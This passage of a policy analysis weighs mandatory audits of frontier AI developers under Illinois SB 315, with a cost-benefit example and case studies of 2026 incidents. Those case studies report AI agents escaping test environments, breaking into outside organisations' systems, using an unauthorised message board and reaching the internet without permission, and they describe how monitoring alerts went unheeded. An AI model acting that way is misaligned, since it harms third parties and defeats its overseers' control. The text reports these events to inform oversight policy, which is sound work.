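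A legislature could require scheduled reviews of prescribed audit methods, perhaps every two years, so that no method survives only because nobody looked at it. But reviewers need evidence, and an agency with no staff to collect it may simply renew the old rule. Legislators could instead make a prescribed test expire unless the agency readopts it. They would then need a fallback, since an expired test with no replacement would leave auditors without guidance.

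A mandate could also require auditors to publish their methods. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) argues that keeping audit reports private slows public learning about auditing standards. If auditors publish which tests they rejected and why, other firms can avoid repeating the same mistakes. But disclosure rules can be weak without enforcement, as in New York. Employers there had to state when they first used a tool, yet Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date in 86% of the audits. Some employers or auditors also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the record of what had changed. The researchers recommend a public archive that keeps every version.

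Inspecting auditors helps keep their disclosures accurate, because an inspector can ask to see the evidence behind a sentence in the report and repeat part of the test. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives good evidence that this can work. It describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent people to repeat some measurements. Auditors became more truthful, and factories reduced their pollution.

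The experiment combined several changes, so it doesn't show how much inspection alone would achieve. It also involved measurements that a second team could repeat with the same instruments. An inspector can repeat a check of release dates just as easily, but would struggle to repeat a judgement about whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. Auditors who fear inspectors may collect paperwork to defend themselves, which is another form of checkbox compliance. Inspectors can limit this by asking first whether the auditor examined the main risks, and then whether the file is complete.

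### What this means for SB 315

SB 315 doesn't prescribe an audit method, so Illinois can't repeat New York City's mistake of requiring a poor calculation. It also avoids the city's worst problem with scope, which is that a hiring company can claim its software only assists human judgement. A large AI developer would find it much harder to hide its revenue or the approximate size of its models. With roughly five companies covered, a missing audit report would be obvious. The audit duty also falls on the company that holds most of the records, so an Illinois auditor shouldn't have to get them from a reluctant supplier.

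New York sets no minimum standard, so employers can publish a bad ratio and change nothing. Similarly, an Illinois developer can write an undemanding framework and pass an audit of it. Like New York employers, the developer also has reason to fear an honest report, because the state could use the findings to seek a penalty. It can't easily withhold the report, so it is more likely to press the auditor for milder wording or redact the awkward passages. Illinois officials should therefore compare redactions from year to year and ask why whenever a developer replaces its auditor after a critical report.

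Weak methods in the first few reports could become locked in, because other auditors may copy them and SB 315 gives nobody the PCAOB's job of telling auditors to abandon a poor method. But with only about five audits a year, a reviewer could study each one closely.

Illinois legislators could reduce the risk by amending the Act to name a body to publish guidance on audit methods, inspect every audit for the first three years and revise the guidance after each round. They should leave specific safety tests out of the statute. A biological weapons test that was useful in 2026 may be useless to an auditor by 2029, and a developer could keep passing it every year.

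## What waiting costs and what a poor early audit costs

Nobody yet knows how good the first Illinois audits will be, so a legislature considering a similar law has to decide whether it would rather risk waiting too long or requiring poor audits.

If legislators require audits too soon, developers will pay for weak ones, and specialists will spend time on those audits that they could have spent studying frontier models. The first methods may also be hard to replace. False assurance could do more harm than all of this. For example, an official might drop an inquiry after a clean report on a company that had skipped its safety tests. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) supports mandatory vetting of models but warns that badly designed private verifiers, paid by the laboratories, could become rubber stamps.

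If legislators act too late, a developer may break its safety promises for years without any outsider noticing. If an accident then leads to calls for an investigation, there may be no team that knows the company's records. These harms are easy to overlook because undetected breaches go unreported.

### When waiting pays

Economists use the term "option value" for what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. A farmer who is unsure about a new crop can watch a neighbour's field for a season, which gives up a year's possible profit but may avoid a bad investment. If every farmer waits, though, none of them learns how the crop performs.

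Critics of early mandates are right that some information will arrive without a mandate. Researchers will improve their tests, and some developers will invite outside review. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had given METR a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data, though no law required it to.

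Other auditors can learn only a limited amount from this work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing.

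Supporters of mandates answer that much of the missing information, including how to handle an unwilling client, comes from doing audits. A mandate wouldn't remove the redaction problem, since Illinois developers may redact too, but it would produce reports on companies that would never volunteer for an audit.

Other states now have a stronger argument for waiting than Illinois had, because they can watch the audits in Illinois, which had no earlier mandate for frontier AI audits to learn from.

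### A two-year example

The numbers in this example are invented, and serve only to show how the answer depends on the assumptions. Suppose that each year one of five developers seriously breaks a safety promise. A legislature can require audits in both years, or wait and require them only in the second. Assume that:

- each year's audits cost $10 million, including the other work that specialists give up
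- catching the breach prevents $50 million of harm
- missing it adds $10 million of harm, because people trust the clean report
- first-year audits have a 30% chance of catching the breach
- a year of compulsory audits raises that chance to 50%
- a year of voluntary work raises it only to 35%

In the first year, audits prevent an average of $15 million of harm. False assurance does $7 million of harm and the audits cost $10 million, so the public loses $2 million. In the second year, the better audits prevent $25 million of harm, while false assurance and audit costs total $15 million, for a gain of $10 million. The total gain over two years is $8 million. If a legislature waits, the public gains only $1 million, all in the second year.

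| Change in assumptions | Audits in both years | Waiting a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$8 million | +$1 million | Audits in both years |
| Voluntary work also raises detection to 50% | +$8 million | +$10 million | Waiting |
| Compulsory audits raise detection only to 35% | −$1 million | +$1 million | Waiting |
| False assurance costs $20 million per missed breach | −$4 million | $0, because the legislature drops the plan | Waiting |
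| Voluntary work raises detection to 50%, and catching a breach prevents $100 million of harm | +$48 million | +$35 million | Audits in both years |

With the original costs, waiting is the better choice once voluntary work raises the detection rate above about 47%. It is also better if auditors learn little from the first audits, which could happen if nobody compared the reports.

When false assurance is expensive, waiting has another advantage, called option value. If each missed breach cost $20 million, a legislature that waited would find that audits still weren't worth having in the second year, and it could abandon the idea without having paid for the first round.

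When breaches do enough harm, even poor first-year audits are worth their cost, and waiting only loses a year of benefits. Two people who agree about the quality of audits could therefore still disagree about the mandate if one expects catastrophic breaches and the other expects minor ones.

### The open test environment

The detection rate is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, but two incidents from 2026 give some idea of what an auditor might have caught.

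In July, Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside evaluation firm that had built the test environments, noticed the problem until Anthropic searched its records, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, so the weakness had gone unnoticed for about six months.

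An auditor who read samples of the test records would probably have missed the break-ins. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs, and only six involved a break-in, so someone who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. An auditor who tried to reach the internet from one of the affected machines would have found the problem in minutes. Anthropic says that careful checks of all the routes to the internet would have helped reveal it sooner.

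It is less clear that a compliance auditor would have made that check, because the auditor needs a commitment to check against. Anthropic did not say in its July account whether a written rule required staff to check that test machines were offline. An open connection isn't always a fault, either. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that realistic tests sometimes need one, and it now plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with its customers. An auditor who had asked for a written description of the set-up might at least have reported that it was missing or unclear.

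Some facts that would settle the matter are not public. Irregular traced the issue it described to a single test scenario, while Anthropic's first three incidents happened in three different scenarios, so outsiders can't tell how many environments were open or how likely an auditor was to pick one. It's also unclear whether the "materials" auditors would be entitled to under SB 315 include a supplier's machines.

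A thorough examination could therefore have found this weakness, but an auditor who read only the company's policies would probably have given it a clean report.

The aftermath also shows that a confident early conclusion can mislead. Anthropic said in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' behaviour. After further analysis, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It now thinks the models acted recklessly and reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. It also says its pre-release auditing had not warned of misalignment this severe. An annual auditor who had signed off on the July explanation might not have corrected it until the following year.

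### The warnings at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case for compliance audits. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's agents escaped from their test environment partly by using previously unknown software flaws. A compliance auditor could hardly have found those flaws.

Auditors can more easily examine how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. After another alert on July 5, the leaders in charge of the response did not know that the message board existed. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents got back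 onto the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

An auditor could have looked for this weakness before any of it happened, for example by picking ten old alerts, asking who had heard about each one, and checking who had the authority to stop a test. That would be a reasonable part of the assessment of internal controls that SB 315 requires.

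Whether the auditor would have found a breach depends on OpenAI's rules. If OpenAI had a rule that staff must stop a test after such an alert, the June decision broke it. If the rules left the decision to on-call staff, they complied, and an auditor could have approved a dangerous arrangement. OpenAI's account of the decision includes the staff's advice but no rule behind it. In August the company was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

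The independent investigation doesn't settle this. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, which leaves out the weeks when staff received the first warnings.

Timing would have limited an annual audit too. The late May sightings came only about six weeks before the July escape, so an auditor who finished in April would have seen none of these warnings. Brundage and colleagues say an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want serious incidents to trigger extra reviews, but SB 315 requires only the yearly audit.

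### What audits cost and who can do them

Even if audits catch only some breaches, their fees are a weak reason to wait. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more, so five audits a year would cost at least $5 million. At $5 million, they would pay for themselves if they reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by half a percentage point. That is a modest requirement, although nobody could measure so small a change.

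Testing what models can do is more expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the evaluation company EquiStamp would need unpublished software flaws for a harder cybersecurity test. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Sexton says the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $15 million, and he wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. A compliance auditor wouldn't need to buy unpublished flaws, so these figures are of little use for estimating what the Illinois audits will cost.

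The supply of qualified people limits audits more than money does. One organization, METR, investigated OpenAI's incident in August and published three reviews or assessments of Anthropic in October and November. For one of them, Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR also agreed to spend at least eight weeks investigating Anthropic's own incidents. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of an AI agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months.

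If a mandate drew model specialists into checking publication dates, they would have less time for work that is more useful to the public. Developers can avoid this by hiring accountants and security auditors for most of a compliance audit and using model specialists only where needed. METR would be an unlikely choice for the whole audit anyway, since NDTV reports that it takes no payment for its evaluations.

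When few firms do the testing, one firm's mistake can also affect several developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta said their models had reached the public internet during testing by Irregular, according to The Record. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation, which leaves little time to check the set-up. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release, rather than the weeks they used to get. Compliance auditors should be under less pressure, because they can examine a year's records without delaying a release.

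Higher demand might draw more people into auditing. According to an August commentary in Fortune (2026), licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would make independent verification a distinct field and attract engineers. That is plausible, but specialists take time to train, so the first Illinois auditors will have to hire from those already available.

### Why five firms complicate both estimates

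Critics can easily overstate the shortage of auditors, because there are only about five developers to audit. If each audit needed eight people, Illinois would need 40, or fewer if some worked on more than one audit. Critics have a better argument about specialists, because taking even ten people away from incident investigations could matter if only a few dozen can do that work.

Supporters can just as easily overstate how much people will learn from the first audits. If each of the five audits had a 45% chance of uncovering a serious breach, all five would still find nothing about one year in 20. A first year without findings would therefore not show either that developers were keeping their promises or that auditors were missing breaches.

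The two-year example also favors supporters by assuming that a single round of five audits raises the detection rate from 30% to 50%. If the rate rose to only 38%, waiting would be slightly better.
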